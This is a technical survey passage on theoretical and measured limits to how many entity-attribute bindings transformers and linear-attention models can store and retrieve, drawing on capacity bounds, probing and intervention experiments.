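# Theoretical limits on how many bindings a transformer can maintain

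## What it means for a transformer to hold a binding

In the study of language models, a binding is a link that a particular text sets up between an entity and one of its attributes. In the text "Ann has the lamp. Bob has the map. Cara has the coin.", the entities are Ann, Bob and Cara, and their attributes are the objects they have. A model that continues "Bob has the" with "map" must somehow have attached the map to Bob and not to Ann, although all the people and objects appear within a few words of each other. The load, K, is the number of bindings a model must hold at the same time, so K = 3 for this text.

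How large K can grow is partly a mathematical question, because a transformer (the neural network design behind nearly all large language models) has parts of finite size. It is also partly an experimental question, because trained models often fail at values of K far below the mathematical limit.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, formally defined the task as a context built from n entities and n attributes, followed by a query about one of the entities. In their running example, the text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name Bob's city. The weights, the numbers fixed by training, supply the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. The link between Bob and Thailand appears only in the text, so the model has to hold it in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while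 processing the text. Entities can also be objects. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used sentences such as "The coffee is in Box Z", where the box is the entity and its content is the attribute.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position its own vector of d numbers. This vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and d is its width. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers.

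Each layer does two kinds of work. A feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and it does so through units called heads, of which a layer has H. In a head, position i computes a query vector q, and each position j up to and including i supplies a key vector k and a value vector v. The head compares the query with every key by a dot product, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and returns the weighted sum of the values:

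output at i = Σ softmax(q_i · k_j) v_j, summed over all j ≤ i

If one key matches the query much better than the others, its position gets nearly all the weight, and the head in effect copies that position's value.

Because j never exceeds i, later text cannot change the vectors at earlier positions. A running model therefore computes each position's keys and values once and stores them in the KV cache, which grows with the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache for a text of 32,000 tokens at 512 MiB in a single layer with 32 heads. The recurrent layer in the same comparison folds everything into one state of about 1 MiB, however long the text is.

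Precision, written p, is the number of bits that the computation uses for each number. Theoretical work either fixes p or lets it grow with the logarithm of the text length, since telling n positions apart takes log2 n bits (15 bits for 32,768 positions). Each layer computes all positions at the same time from the results of the layer below, so a chain of steps in which each needs the previous result must run through successive layers, and the number of layers does not grow with the text length.

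### Storing, finding and changing

A transformer stores a binding when its activations depend on who has what. After "Ann has the lamp", at least one vector must differ from what it would have been if the text had given the lamp to Bob. Representing the words alone is not enough, because a network could encode that the text mentions Ann, Bob, a lamp and a map without encoding that Ann has the lamp.

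Word order limits where a model can store a binding. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, point out that the vector at an entity depends only on the text up to that entity, so the vector at "Ann" cannot contain information about the lamp, which comes later. It can contain something like an address, which the vector at "lamp" can then contain too. Feng and Steinhardt found that models mark both the entity and the attribute with the same binding identifier, by adding one vector to the entity and a matching one to the attribute.

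To complete "Bob has the", the model must find Bob's binding. The last position must form a query vector that matches the key vector at "map" better than those at "lamp" and "coin", and an attention head must then copy the value at "map". This can fail even when the binding is stored correctly. If the three key vectors are too similar, the head spreads its attention over all three positions and returns a blend of their values.

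From the outside the two failures look the same. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a simple model of recall:

recall = b + (1 − b) · s · a

Here s is the probability that the network has retained the binding, a is the probability that it retrieves a retained binding, and b is the probability of a correct guess. In their tests b is 0.04, because there are 25 possible answers. If recall is 0.52, then s · a = 0.5. The network may have retained half the bindings and retrieved all of those, or retained all of them and retrieved half. A curve of recall against load can't distinguish these cases without other evidence.

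Bindings have to change when the text reports an event. The example could continue with "Ann and Bob swap. Bob and Cara swap." Ann then has the map, Bob the coin and Cara the lamp, though no sentence mentions Cara and the lamp together. The load is still 3, but T, the number of updates, has risen to 2. Static recall means returning an attribute that has not changed since the text stated it, while state tracking means working out the current bindings after a series of updates.

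Some updates are much harder to follow than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts them into four levels by analogy with variables in a program. Values at the first level are written once and never change. Updates at the second level overwrite the old value with a stated one ("Ann now has the coin instead"), those at the third refer to the old value ("Ann gets five more coins"), and those at the fourth refer to other variables, as swaps do. The latest statement about Ann is enough to answer a question after an overwrite, but if Ann swaps with Bob, the answer depends on what Bob had at that moment, which may depend on an earlier swap.

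A model could update a binding when the text describes a change, or wait until the query. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for evidence of both in texts about seven boxes, with sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on CodeLlama-13B's internal vectors at the last position before the answer. For objects mentioned in the text, probes that predicted whether an object was in the queried box reached almost 0.9 accuracy, where chance is about 0.5. Probes that predicted which box each object was in stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. The model apparently didn't keep an up-to-date table of all the boxes, but gathered the relevant facts once the query specified a box. Linear probes can miss information stored in another format,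 so these results are evidence against a running table but don't rule one out.

Success at static recall is therefore weak evidence about updating. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge this limit in their own experiments, where the trials contain no events and a perfect lookup would pass every one without any rule for updating bindings. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (2026) draws the same distinction and tests whether four instruction-tuned models can both form and update associations.

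### How many bits K bindings take

Suppose that the K entities are known in advance and that each has one of N attributes, with repeats allowed. There are N^K possible assignments. A store that supports a correct answer to every query must be in a different state for each assignment, because two assignments that shared a state would give the same answers, and for at least one entity one of those answers would be wrong. A store of B bits has 2^B states, so

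2^B ≥ N^K, which gives B ≥ K log2 N.

For K = 1,000 and N = 1,000, this comes to about 9,970 bits. If no two entities can share an attribute, there are 1,000! possible assignments and the figure falls to about 8,530. Even if one answer in ten may be wrong, storing random assignments still requires at least about 8,500 bits by Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If the store must also record which entities the text named, out of some larger pool, it needs more bits.

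The bound applies to any channel through which all the bindings must pass. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) applies it to recurrent networks by imagining two people who share one network. The sender runs the network over the list of facts and passes on only the final state, which has m numbers of p bits. The receiver continues from that state with any query they choose. If the network is always right, the receiver can recover every item on the list, so the mp bits must contain the whole list. This argument limits a single vector in the residual stream but not a transformer as a whole, because the last position can attend to every earlier one, and the 512 MiB cache above holds about 4.3 billion bits per layer.

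A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, nominally enough for about 6,600 bindings of the kind just counted. That figure counts every bit, but a bit is useful only if the rest of the network responds to it. Attention reads vectors through dot products and weighted sums, where a difference in the last digit of a coordinate is easily lost to rounding or among the contributions of other stored items. The vector also has to carry the identity of the current word and whatever the model needs to predict the next one.

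Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze a model, placed one trainable vector in front of its input, and adjusted that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. They measured capacity as the reduction, in bits, in the model's uncertainty about the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best vectors supplied about 4,870 bits on passages from books and about 4,540 on random words, or about 7% of the nominal 65,536. The thousand bindings would take up less than a sixth of the nominal capacity, but they would need twice as many bits as these vectors supplied. Width alone does not determine capacity, since Pythia-2.8B could reproduce only 128 tokens from one vector, while the smaller and narrower Pythia-1.4B could reproduce 160.

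Even 7% probably overestimates what a model uses in ordinary operation, because an optimiser searched for each vector, one text at a time, whereas a working model must compute its own vectors in a single pass. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that placing such a vector in front of a prompt lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, even though the original text was still there, and that performance on free-generation tasks collapsed almost entirely. The vector made the model produce the right words but gave it no information that it could use for anything else. They also found that capacity rose with the number of layers kept in the model that decodes the vector, so the measured capacity depends partly on that model and not only on the vector.

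However, these measurements are only lower bounds. Running the search differently raised the average length of perfectly reproduced text for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1,440 tokens to about 1,700, and a better search might raise it further.

Extra precision seems to add little capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured a capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, a gain of 9%. That result concerns facts stored in weights during training, and it applies to activations only by analogy.

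### Three senses of "can"

Statements that a transformer can or cannot hold K bindings often talk past each other, because "can" has several meanings in this literature.

In proofs about expressivity, a transformer can do a task if some setting of its weights gives the right answer on every input. These proofs don't show how to find those weights. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses a strict version of this definition, in which a single model must be right on inputs of every length. Bhattamishra and colleagues allow a new, slightly larger model for each maximum length and ask how fast the size must grow. A task may be impossible under the strict version but require only slow growth in model size under the looser one.

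A weaker requirement is that the model succeed with high probability on random inputs. If a text has 100 people, one swap, and a query about a person picked at random, a model that ignores the swap is right 98% of the time, even though it cannot update any binding. Impossibility proofs usually rely on the worst input, which may be rare, but some cover random inputs. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) cites such a proof for one-layer transformers on function composition, where the answer to one lookup is the question for the next.

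Finally, "can" may describe what trained models do. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested open models of up to 12 billion parameters and recorded the smallest number of bindings at which a model's recall fell below halfway between chance and its score on a single binding. Across the 29 models they could measure, this number ranged from 3 to 24, the most their test allowed, and the counting bound does not predict values this low.

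A proof in one of these senses does not settle the others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reviews results showing that transformers with fixed precision can express every write-once problem, but the transformers trained on such problems for the paper failed to generalise. Conversely, even when the theory allows somewhat more precision, transformers cannot express some overwriting problems at unlimited length, yet commercial models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families did well on the benchmark's finite-length overwriting tasks.

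*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) similarly warns that a proof about depth concerns whether a solution can be constructed and leaves open whether training would find it. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) reports a clear gap between what can be constructed and what training finds in state-space models, a recurrent family. Still, if no weights are right on every input, then every trained model errs on some input, though the proof may not show how long or unusual that input has to be.

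### Four candidate bottlenecks

The residual stream may be too narrow when several bindings have to share one vector, as in the prompts that *Slot Machines* (2026) describes, where one token position must carry more than one entity. An attention layer may pass on too little information, since a proof in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) limits what a one-layer transformer can deliver to the answering position to the order of H · d · p bits. The model may have too few layers when bindings change, because an update that depends on the result of an earlier one may need further layers. The learned code may also fail before any of these limits is reached, as when models fall back on a noisy record of each entity's position in the list, which *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) documents.

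## The case that vector width sets the limit

A model's width d is fixed before training, but a text can introduce any number of people and objects. If bindings take up room in the residual stream, enough of them must fill it. The number that fits depends on how the model encodes a binding.

### Binding by addition

Feng and Steinhardt stated their hypothesis about binding identifiers as two sums. For the k-th pair in a text, with entity e and attribute a,

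vector at the entity = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

vector at the attribute = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms depend only on the word, and the two b terms, which make up the identifier, depend only on k. When asked about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose identifier matches his.

The f and b terms never appear separately, but averaging can isolate the difference between two b terms. If the sum is right, subtracting the first attribute's vector from the second's and averaging over many texts cancels the f terms and leaves b_A(2) − b_A(1). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples in LLaMA-30B, using texts with two people and two countries. They then added it to the first attribute's vector and subtracted it from the second's. This should swap the identifiers without changing the f terms, so that the model gives each person the other's country.

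Swapping the identifiers on the two countries made the model reliably give the wrong person's answer. Accuracy on the two people fell from 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.00 and 0.03, whereas random guessing between the two countries would have scored about 0.5. Swapping the identifiers on the people instead gave 0.00 and 0.01. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped both, the identifiers matched again and accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size.

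The same identifiers also worked across tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the identifiers with ones estimated from other kinds of text. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own identifiers, 0.87 with identifiers from texts that list all the entities before any attributes, and 0.71 with identifiers from questions about coloured shapes. Random directions gave 0.31, close to the 0.33 expected by chance. The transfer suggests that the model reserves some part of the residual stream for identifiers, whatever the text is about. However, they also found a question-answering task in which the model bound entities and attributes in a different way.

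### How many identifiers fit

A model can use identifiers only if it can tell them apart. To see how far apart they must be, Feng and Steinhardt erased the identifiers from a two-pair text in LLaMA-13B and added new ones chosen from the plane spanned by two measured differences. Many of the new combinations worked as well as the natural ones, but accuracy fell to about 50% when the two identifiers were close together. Valid identifiers therefore form a continuous space, and their number is limited by how many vectors fit in that space while staying far enough apart for the model to distinguish them.

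A standard calculation gives a first estimate. Take M unit vectors in random directions in d dimensions, and call two of them too close if the cosine of the angle between them is above e or below −e. The cosine of a random pair is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so the chance that a given pair is too close is at most about 2 exp(−e²d/2). There are about M²/2 pairs. The expected number of pairs that are too close is then at most about M² exp(−e²d/2), which stays below one as long as

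M < exp(e²d/4)

For d = 4,096 and e = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24 and M is about 28,000. Doubling the tolerance to e = 0.2 raises M to about 6 × 10^17, so the estimate is extremely sensitive to this choice. By these estimates, no realistic text would use up the identifiers.

This estimate assumes that identifiers can use all 4,096 dimensions. If the model reserves a small subspace for them, the dimension of that subspace replaces d. With 30 dimensions, even the generous tolerance e = 0.5 gives exp(1.875), or about 6, so a wide model could still run out of distinguishable identifiers. The 30 is only an illustration, since Feng and Steinhardt varied the identifiers within a plane and did not establish the dimension of the whole subspace.

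However, the formula describes what random directions achieve, and training doesn't have to choose at random. A space of 30 dimensions obviously contains 30 exactly perpendicular vectors, five times the random estimate. If some overlap is allowed, a careful arrangement does far better still. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, used an optimiser to spread up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible in spaces of 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The results fitted

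M ≈ d · exp(e²d/1.293)

which at e = 0.5 comes to about 10,000 vectors in 30 dimensions, just outside the range of the tests.

Guha also tried to estimate real models' tolerance from the cosines between the vectors they assign to the tokens in their vocabulary. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, this gave e = 0.0645. At that tolerance, a version of the random formula fitted to the best of 1,000 draws gives only 277 vectors, although the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. A more elaborate fit to the optimised arrangements gives about 40 million.

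These large numbers are uncertain. The simpler formula above gives about 2 billion for the same model, fifty times as many, and both formulas extrapolate far beyond the 32,000 vectors that Guha arranged. The tolerance is a rule of thumb, the mean of the cosines plus two standard deviations, and it comes from word vectors, which may differ from identifiers. Identifiers must also share the available directions with everything else the model represents. Still, the random estimate of 6 is not an upper limit. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured limits of 3 to 24 bindings, which a shortage of distinguishable directions could explain only if the subspace were small and training had used it badly.

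### How many bindings fit in one sum

So far each binding has had its own token positions, and only the identifiers had to be distinct. Width becomes a much tighter constraint if several bindings have to share one vector.

An additive scheme works only while the items stay in separate vectors. Suppose that Ann has the lamp and Bob has the map, and a model adds the vectors at "lamp" and "map" to carry both in one place. The result is f_A(lamp) + b_A(1) + f_A(map) + b_A(2). If Ann had the map and Bob the lamp, the sum would have the same four terms, so it doesn't record which identifier belongs to which object.

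Storing several bindings in one vector requires an operation that mixes entity and attribute before the addition. The classic designs come from vector symbolic architectures, a family of systems that represent symbols by long random vectors and combine them by simple arithmetic. In one common version, every entity and every attribute is a vector of d random signs, each +1 or −1. To bind two vectors, the system multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, which I will write with a circle:

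x = Ann ∘ lamp + Bob ∘ map + Cara ∘ coin + ...

Multiplying x by Bob's vector undoes the binding, because every sign times itself is 1. The result is the vector for "map" plus K − 1 leftover terms that look random. To find out what Bob has, the system takes the dot product of this result with each of the N possible attribute vectors and picks the attribute with the highest value.

Interference is now easy to calculate. The correct attribute scores d from its own term. Each leftover term adds a sum of d random signs, with standard deviation √d, and because their variances add, all of them together have a standard deviation of about √(Kd). A wrong attribute gets only this noise. But there are N − 1 wrong attributes, and the highest of about N such noise values lies around √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero. The correct attribute typically wins if

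d > √(Kd) · √(2 ln N), which gives K < d / (2 ln N)

For d = 4,096 and N = 1,000, this is about 300 bindings. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has enough bits for 6,600, so reading by dot product uses less than 5% of the nominal capacity.

Recall doesn't suddenly stop at 300. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, derived the probability of a correct answer at any load:

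p = ∫ φ(h) · Φ(h + s)^(N−1) dh

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability, h is the random error in the correct item's score, and s is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is √(d/K) in this case. The exponent is N − 1 because all N − 1 wrong candidates must score lower than the correct one. With d = 4,096 and N = 1,000, the formula gives about 67% correct at K = 300, 97% at K = 150 and 99.8% at K = 100. A store that must nearly always be right can therefore hold only about a third as many bindings as the headline figure.

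Frady and colleagues also calculated how much information such a vector carries, and found about half a bit per coordinate for many different designs. At that rate, 4,096 coordinates carry about 2,000 bits, enough for about 200 bindings if each attribute is one of a thousand. They then trained a recurrent network to find a better way of superposing the items, and it did no better than the random codes.

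The figure of half a bit per coordinate applies to random codes that a system reads with a single round of dot products. Kuratov and colleagues got about 1.2 bits per coordinate from optimised vectors, using a whole language model to decode them.

Proofs give the same dependence on K and N without assuming normal noise. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2026) studies a version of the scheme that rounds each coordinate of the sum back to +1 or −1. It proves that a width proportional to K log(N/δ) is enough to test reliably whether a given pair is in the store, where N is the number of symbols and δ is the permitted probability of failure. This doesn't show that smaller widths fail, but counting bits gives a lower limit for vectors of signs. A vector of d signs holds only d bits, so d must be at least K log2 N, and no design could keep more than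 411 of these bindings in 4,096 signs. The simple scheme is therefore the best possible, up to a constant factor.

Clarkson and colleagues also found that the timing of rounding affects how well a vector preserves early items. If the system adds ten vectors and rounds once, each coordinate agrees with the first item about 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. If it rounds after adding each vector, agreement drops to 50.1%. In that case, agreement after r items is 1/2 + 1/2^r, so it approaches chance exponentially as items are added. A residual stream isn't rounded to signs, but the result suggests that a vector's capacity also depends on how a system writes to it.

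### From vectors to matrices

A memory can also be a matrix. Each stored pair contributes a d × d table, called the outer product, which contains every coordinate of the attribute's vector u multiplied by every coordinate of the entity's vector v. The matrix is the sum of these tables. Multiplying it by Bob's vector gives approximately the vector for "map", with interference from every other entity whose vector isn't exactly perpendicular to Bob's.

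Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, determined exactly how many pairs such a matrix can hold when the vectors are random. They required that each of the K entities give its own attribute a higher score than any of the other K − 1. As K grows, the critical size is

d² = 2K ln K

If d² is larger than 2K ln K by any fixed percentage, then with high probability some matrix gets every pair right, but if it is smaller by any fixed percentage, no matrix does. The reasoning behind the formula is the same as for a vector. When the correct score is about 1, each wrong score has a standard deviation of about √K/d, and the largest of K wrong scores is about √(2K ln K)/d. The threshold is where the correct score equals the largest wrong score, and the hard part was proving that no matrix can beat it.

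The threshold applies to the best possible matrix, which may not be a plain sum of outer products. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the plain sum succeeds when d² exceeds 8K ln K. To reach the constant 2, they used the plain sum for most coordinates and reserved a small block of coordinates to repair the pairs that came out wrong. For a 128 × 128 matrix, the formula with constant 8 gives about 350 pairs, and the formula with constant 2 gives about 1,160.

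Matrices hold more bindings than vectors simply because they have more entries. A 64 × 64 matrix has 4,096 entries and reaches its threshold at about 350 pairs. The vector formula, d/(2 ln N), also gives 350 for a vector of 4,096 coordinates with 350 possible attributes. The two results aren't quite equivalent, because the vector formula describes a typical query to a plain sum and the matrix theorem requires every query to succeed. But both imply that one binding takes about 2 ln N stored numbers, whether they are arranged as a vector or a matrix.

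In trained networks that use linear attention, each linear attention layer's state is exactly a matrix memory. Linear attention omits the softmax and needs less computation than ordinary attention. Without the softmax, a layer doesn't have to store the keys and values of earlier positions separately, because it can add up the outer products of each key with its value and multiply the total by the query. This total has a fixed size and replaces the KV cache.

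Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small linear attention models on lists of random key-value pairs and then queried the keys. With 1,024 numbers in the state, the models retrieved about 32 pairs, or one pair per 32 numbers. That ratio was roughly the same for states of 256 and 4,096 numbers. At a fixed state size, varying the parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made comparatively little difference. Accuracy fell gradually as the list grew, as one would expect from interference.

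In theory, an ideal matrix would need about half as many numbers per pair as the trained models did. Half of the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary served as values, so the formula gives 2 ln 4,096, or about 17 numbers per pair, compared with the measured 32. When the vocabulary was four times as large, the measured figure rose to 36. The formula gives a rise to about 19 if the split between keys and values stayed the same. The agreement is only rough, because a trained model can choose its own keys, but capacity depends on the size of the state and the logarithm of the vocabulary roughly as the theory predicts.

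This capacity is large at the scale of a language model. Based on the small models, Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that one layer with the state size of their language models would retrieve about 3,600 pairs. When they trained such layers on 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens, plain linear attention retrieved 3,018. DeltaNet, a variant that corrects what is already stored under a key before writing a new value, retrieved 3,442.

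Yet language models built from these layers were poor at recall. The test used models of about 340 million parameters and measured how well they predicted a rare word when it reappeared after the same preceding word, at least 512 tokens later. A model with ordinary attention could often predict the repeated word from its first occurrence. The linear models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher on these words, but the difference on ordinary tokens was only −0.02 to 0.04 nats. The size of the state is unlikely to explain this gap, since the texts were only 4,096 tokens long and a single layer can learn to retrieve thousands of pairs.

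Training seems a better explanation. Only about 1.7% of the tokens in the evaluation text were rare word pairs that a model could complete from an earlier occurrence. When Lindqvist and Orvieto rewarded recall more strongly during the last fifth of training, by repeating sentences and giving more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context, the long-distance gap on such pairs closed. The architecture and state size stayed the same, and general language modelling got slightly worse. So even in a network where all bindings share one store of fixed size, the store did not limit ordinary trained models.

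### Two entities at one token

In *Slot Machines*, Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey tested whether an ordinary transformer ever puts several bindings into one vector. They used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and wrote 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or courage, without naming it. They recorded the residual stream at the full stop of each sentence and checked which characters' traits they could read from it.

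An ordinary linear probe was unsuitable because it learns one direction for "patient", while the model might represent "this character is patient" and "the character before this one was patient" in different directions. The researchers therefore trained four sets of linear classifiers together, calling each set a slot. For each character, another trained component set the weight of each slot at a given position. The researchers did not specify what each slot should specialise in.

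Two slots clearly specialized. One read the trait of the character the text was currently describing almost perfectly, and the other read the trait of the character just before with high accuracy. Their weights were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the two kinds of information occupy largely separate directions in the same vector. The traits of earlier characters were harder to read, except for the very first character's, which remained readable deep into the text. Averaged over all characters and positions, accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing.

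A single vector can therefore contain the traits of two people at once. Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses both by transplanting internal vectors from one prompt into another. Suppose that Bob comes right after Alice in a list, and Alice is tall. If the model reads Alice's details from Bob's tokens, changing those tokens should change its answers about her. It did change the answer when the question was who came after Alice. Similar experiments showed that the model also uses the stored information about the previous character to detect when two neighbours have opposite traits. But altering Bob's tokens had virtually no effect when the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, or when it had to name the tall character. In both cases, altering Alice's own tokens changed the answer.

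Some sentences almost force a model to store two bindings at one token position. The paper gives the example "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" comes after both people and both verbs, so its position has to reflect both that Alice prepares the food and that Bob consumes it. The researchers tested several models on 400 such prompts, each with two possible answers. A model could get 75% right by attaching one person to each object and guessing about the other, so that score would be weak evidence that it stores both bindings.

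Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, regularly gave wrong answers. The newest closed models in the test, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded most consistently. The difficulty evidently came from how the facts were arranged, not how many there were. Most models were almost perfect when four separate sentences stated the same facts. They also did much better when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets the model attach a separate binding to each name.

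Limited width is a poor explanation for these failures. The sentence requires one position to hold two bindings, and a vector of several thousand coordinates can hold a hundred or more, even with random codes. Qwen3-32B did store two people's traits in one vector but failed to use one of them for certain questions. The open models apparently have not learned a procedure for writing two bindings into one vector and reading either of them back. It is unknown how the newer models succeed, but they may have learned such a procedure, or they may avoid the problem by putting one binding on "food" and the other on the full stop after it. The test also required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing first can restate the sentence as two simple ones.

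### The main objection

The capacity formulas for sums assume that all K bindings pass through one vector or one matrix, which is true of linear attention. But an ordinary transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so neither these formulas nor the counting bound limits it as a whole.

The experiments that support binding by addition also support this objection. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vector at one attribute with a vector from another text, the model gave the new attribute for that entity, and its answer about the other entity did not change. The information about each pair was local to that pair's tokens. Qwen3-32B likewise used Alice's tokens to answer questions about Alice, even though Bob's tokens also held a copy of her trait.

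Width still imposes a limit when bindings are spread across many positions, because their identifiers must differ from each other. A hundred people in a hundred places need a hundred identifiers that the attention heads can tell apart, all drawn from the same d-dimensional space. This limit is looser than the limit on bindings stored as a sum, because the number of nearly perpendicular identifiers grows exponentially with the dimension available to them, while the number of bindings a sum can hold grows only in proportion to d. Width would matter at a few dozen bindings only if the model confined its identifiers to a small part of the residual stream or placed them closer together than it needs to, for instance by encoding little more than their order in the text.

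## The case that storage is cheap because each fact keeps its own position

An ordinary transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so its memory for bindings grows with the text. The width it needs to find the right binding grows much more slowly than the number of facts.

### Looking up one fact among many

In index lookup, a simple form of static recall, the input is a list of K symbols followed by a number i, and the model must output the i-th symbol. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can do this with width and precision of order log K.

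The proof constructs the transformer. Every position i gets a vector T(i) whose dot product with itself is at least 3/4 and whose dot product with any other position's vector is at most 1/4. Because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, K such vectors fit into a space of order log K dimensions. The number i at the end of the list produces the query β · T(i), where β is a multiplier. Position i then scores at least 3β/4 and every other position at most β/4, so the softmax gives position i a weight of at least

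1 / (1 + K · exp(−β/2))

The right symbol gets at least 3/4 of the weight once β is at least 2 ln(3K), which is about 16 for K = 1,000. The value at each position is its symbol written in binary, so each coordinate of the output is at least 3/4 where the right symbol has a 1 and at most 1/4 where it has a 0. A feedforward network can then recover the exact bits.

The multiplier β, also called the inverse temperature, sets how sharp the attention is. As β increases, the softmax shifts its weight from many positions to the best match.

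For recurrent networks, the proof uses the sender and receiver described earlier and a standard result about the INDEX problem. In that problem, the sender has K bits and sends one message, from which the receiver must work out a single bit of the receiver's choice. The message must be of order K bits long, even if the receiver may be wrong a third of the time. If the network's state consists of m numbers with p bits each, m must therefore be at least of order K/p. This bound holds for any update rule, including those of linear attention and state-space models.

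The difference between the architectures is large only when K is large. The previous section's estimate for random directions gives about 440 dimensions for 1,000 position vectors with overlaps of at most 1/4. If each symbol has 1,000 possible values, a recurrent state needs at least about 620 16-bit numbers for the same list, which is not much more. For a list of a million symbols, the position vectors need about 880 dimensions, while the recurrent state needs at least about 620,000 numbers.

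### What the memory costs

This comparison counts the transformer's width but not the K vectors it keeps in its cache. Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge that this may look unfair, and reply that researchers usually compare models with equal numbers of parameters. That's a reasonable way to study what a model of a given size can express, but the cached vectors still take up memory.

*Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) proves that, in general, no program can compute attention with a much smaller cache than the ordinary one. For K positions whose keys and values have d coordinates, where d is at least some constant times log K, any program that computes attention needs memory of order K · d bits. The ordinary cache holds 2Kd numbers, so it is within a constant factor of the smallest possible size.

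Their proof turns attention into a way of reading a table. The sender has a table of K rows and d columns filled with bits. She takes K nearly perpendicular keys, uses the i-th row as the value for the i-th key, feeds all the pairs to the program and hands over the contents of its memory. To read the bit in row i and column j, the receiver enters the i-th key as a query, multiplied by a sharpness β. The softmax puts most of its weight on row i, so the j-th coordinate of the output is close to 1 if the bit is 1 and close to 0 if it is 0. Since this works for every bit in the table, the memory must hold on the order of K · d bits. The receiver can tell the two cases apart if

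β > ln K / (1 − 2e)

where e is the largest overlap between two keys. For K = 1,000 and e = 0.1 this is about 8.6. The result also holds for programs that only approximate the output within a constant factor and that fail one time in ten. When d is smaller than log K, the bound falls to order d · exp(d), because a low-dimensional space doesn't have room for K distinguishable keys.

Bindings alone need much less than this. With 1,000 possible attributes, one binding takes about 10 bits, while the 512 MiB cache for 32,000 tokens mentioned earlier holds about 131,000 bits per token in a single layer. But a compression method has to choose which bits to keep before the question comes. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso, 2026) proves that once attention can sharply retrieve individual tokens, such a method can uniformly beat random sampling only if it uses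 information about future queries, however redundant the cache is. A model that has read a list of a thousand people can't safely drop Ann's entry unless it has reason to expect that nobody will ask about her.

These are worst-case results, and later work has refined them. The early bounds left open how much the memory must grow with the required accuracy, and *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) nearly closed this gap. The same group objects that the worst cases contain queries perfectly aligned with a key, which researchers don't observe in real transformers. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the cosine between any query and any key stays close to zero, and gives an algorithm for this case that uses nearly the least possible memory. Lookup can still work with low cosines, because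 sharp enough attention can put most of the weight on a key whose cosine is only slightly higher than the others.

### A dictionary in four dimensions

Addressing can take even less width than log K if the numbers are precise enough. Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2026), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, constructed a one-layer transformer with an embedding dimension of 4 that can look up any key in a dictionary, however large the vocabulary. The input is a list of key-value pairs followed by a target key, and the model must output the value that belongs to it. Keys and values are tokens from a vocabulary of N. Each pair occupies a single position, as if an earlier layer had already copied "Ann" to the position of "lamp". (A single layer needs far more if the key and its value are at different positions.)

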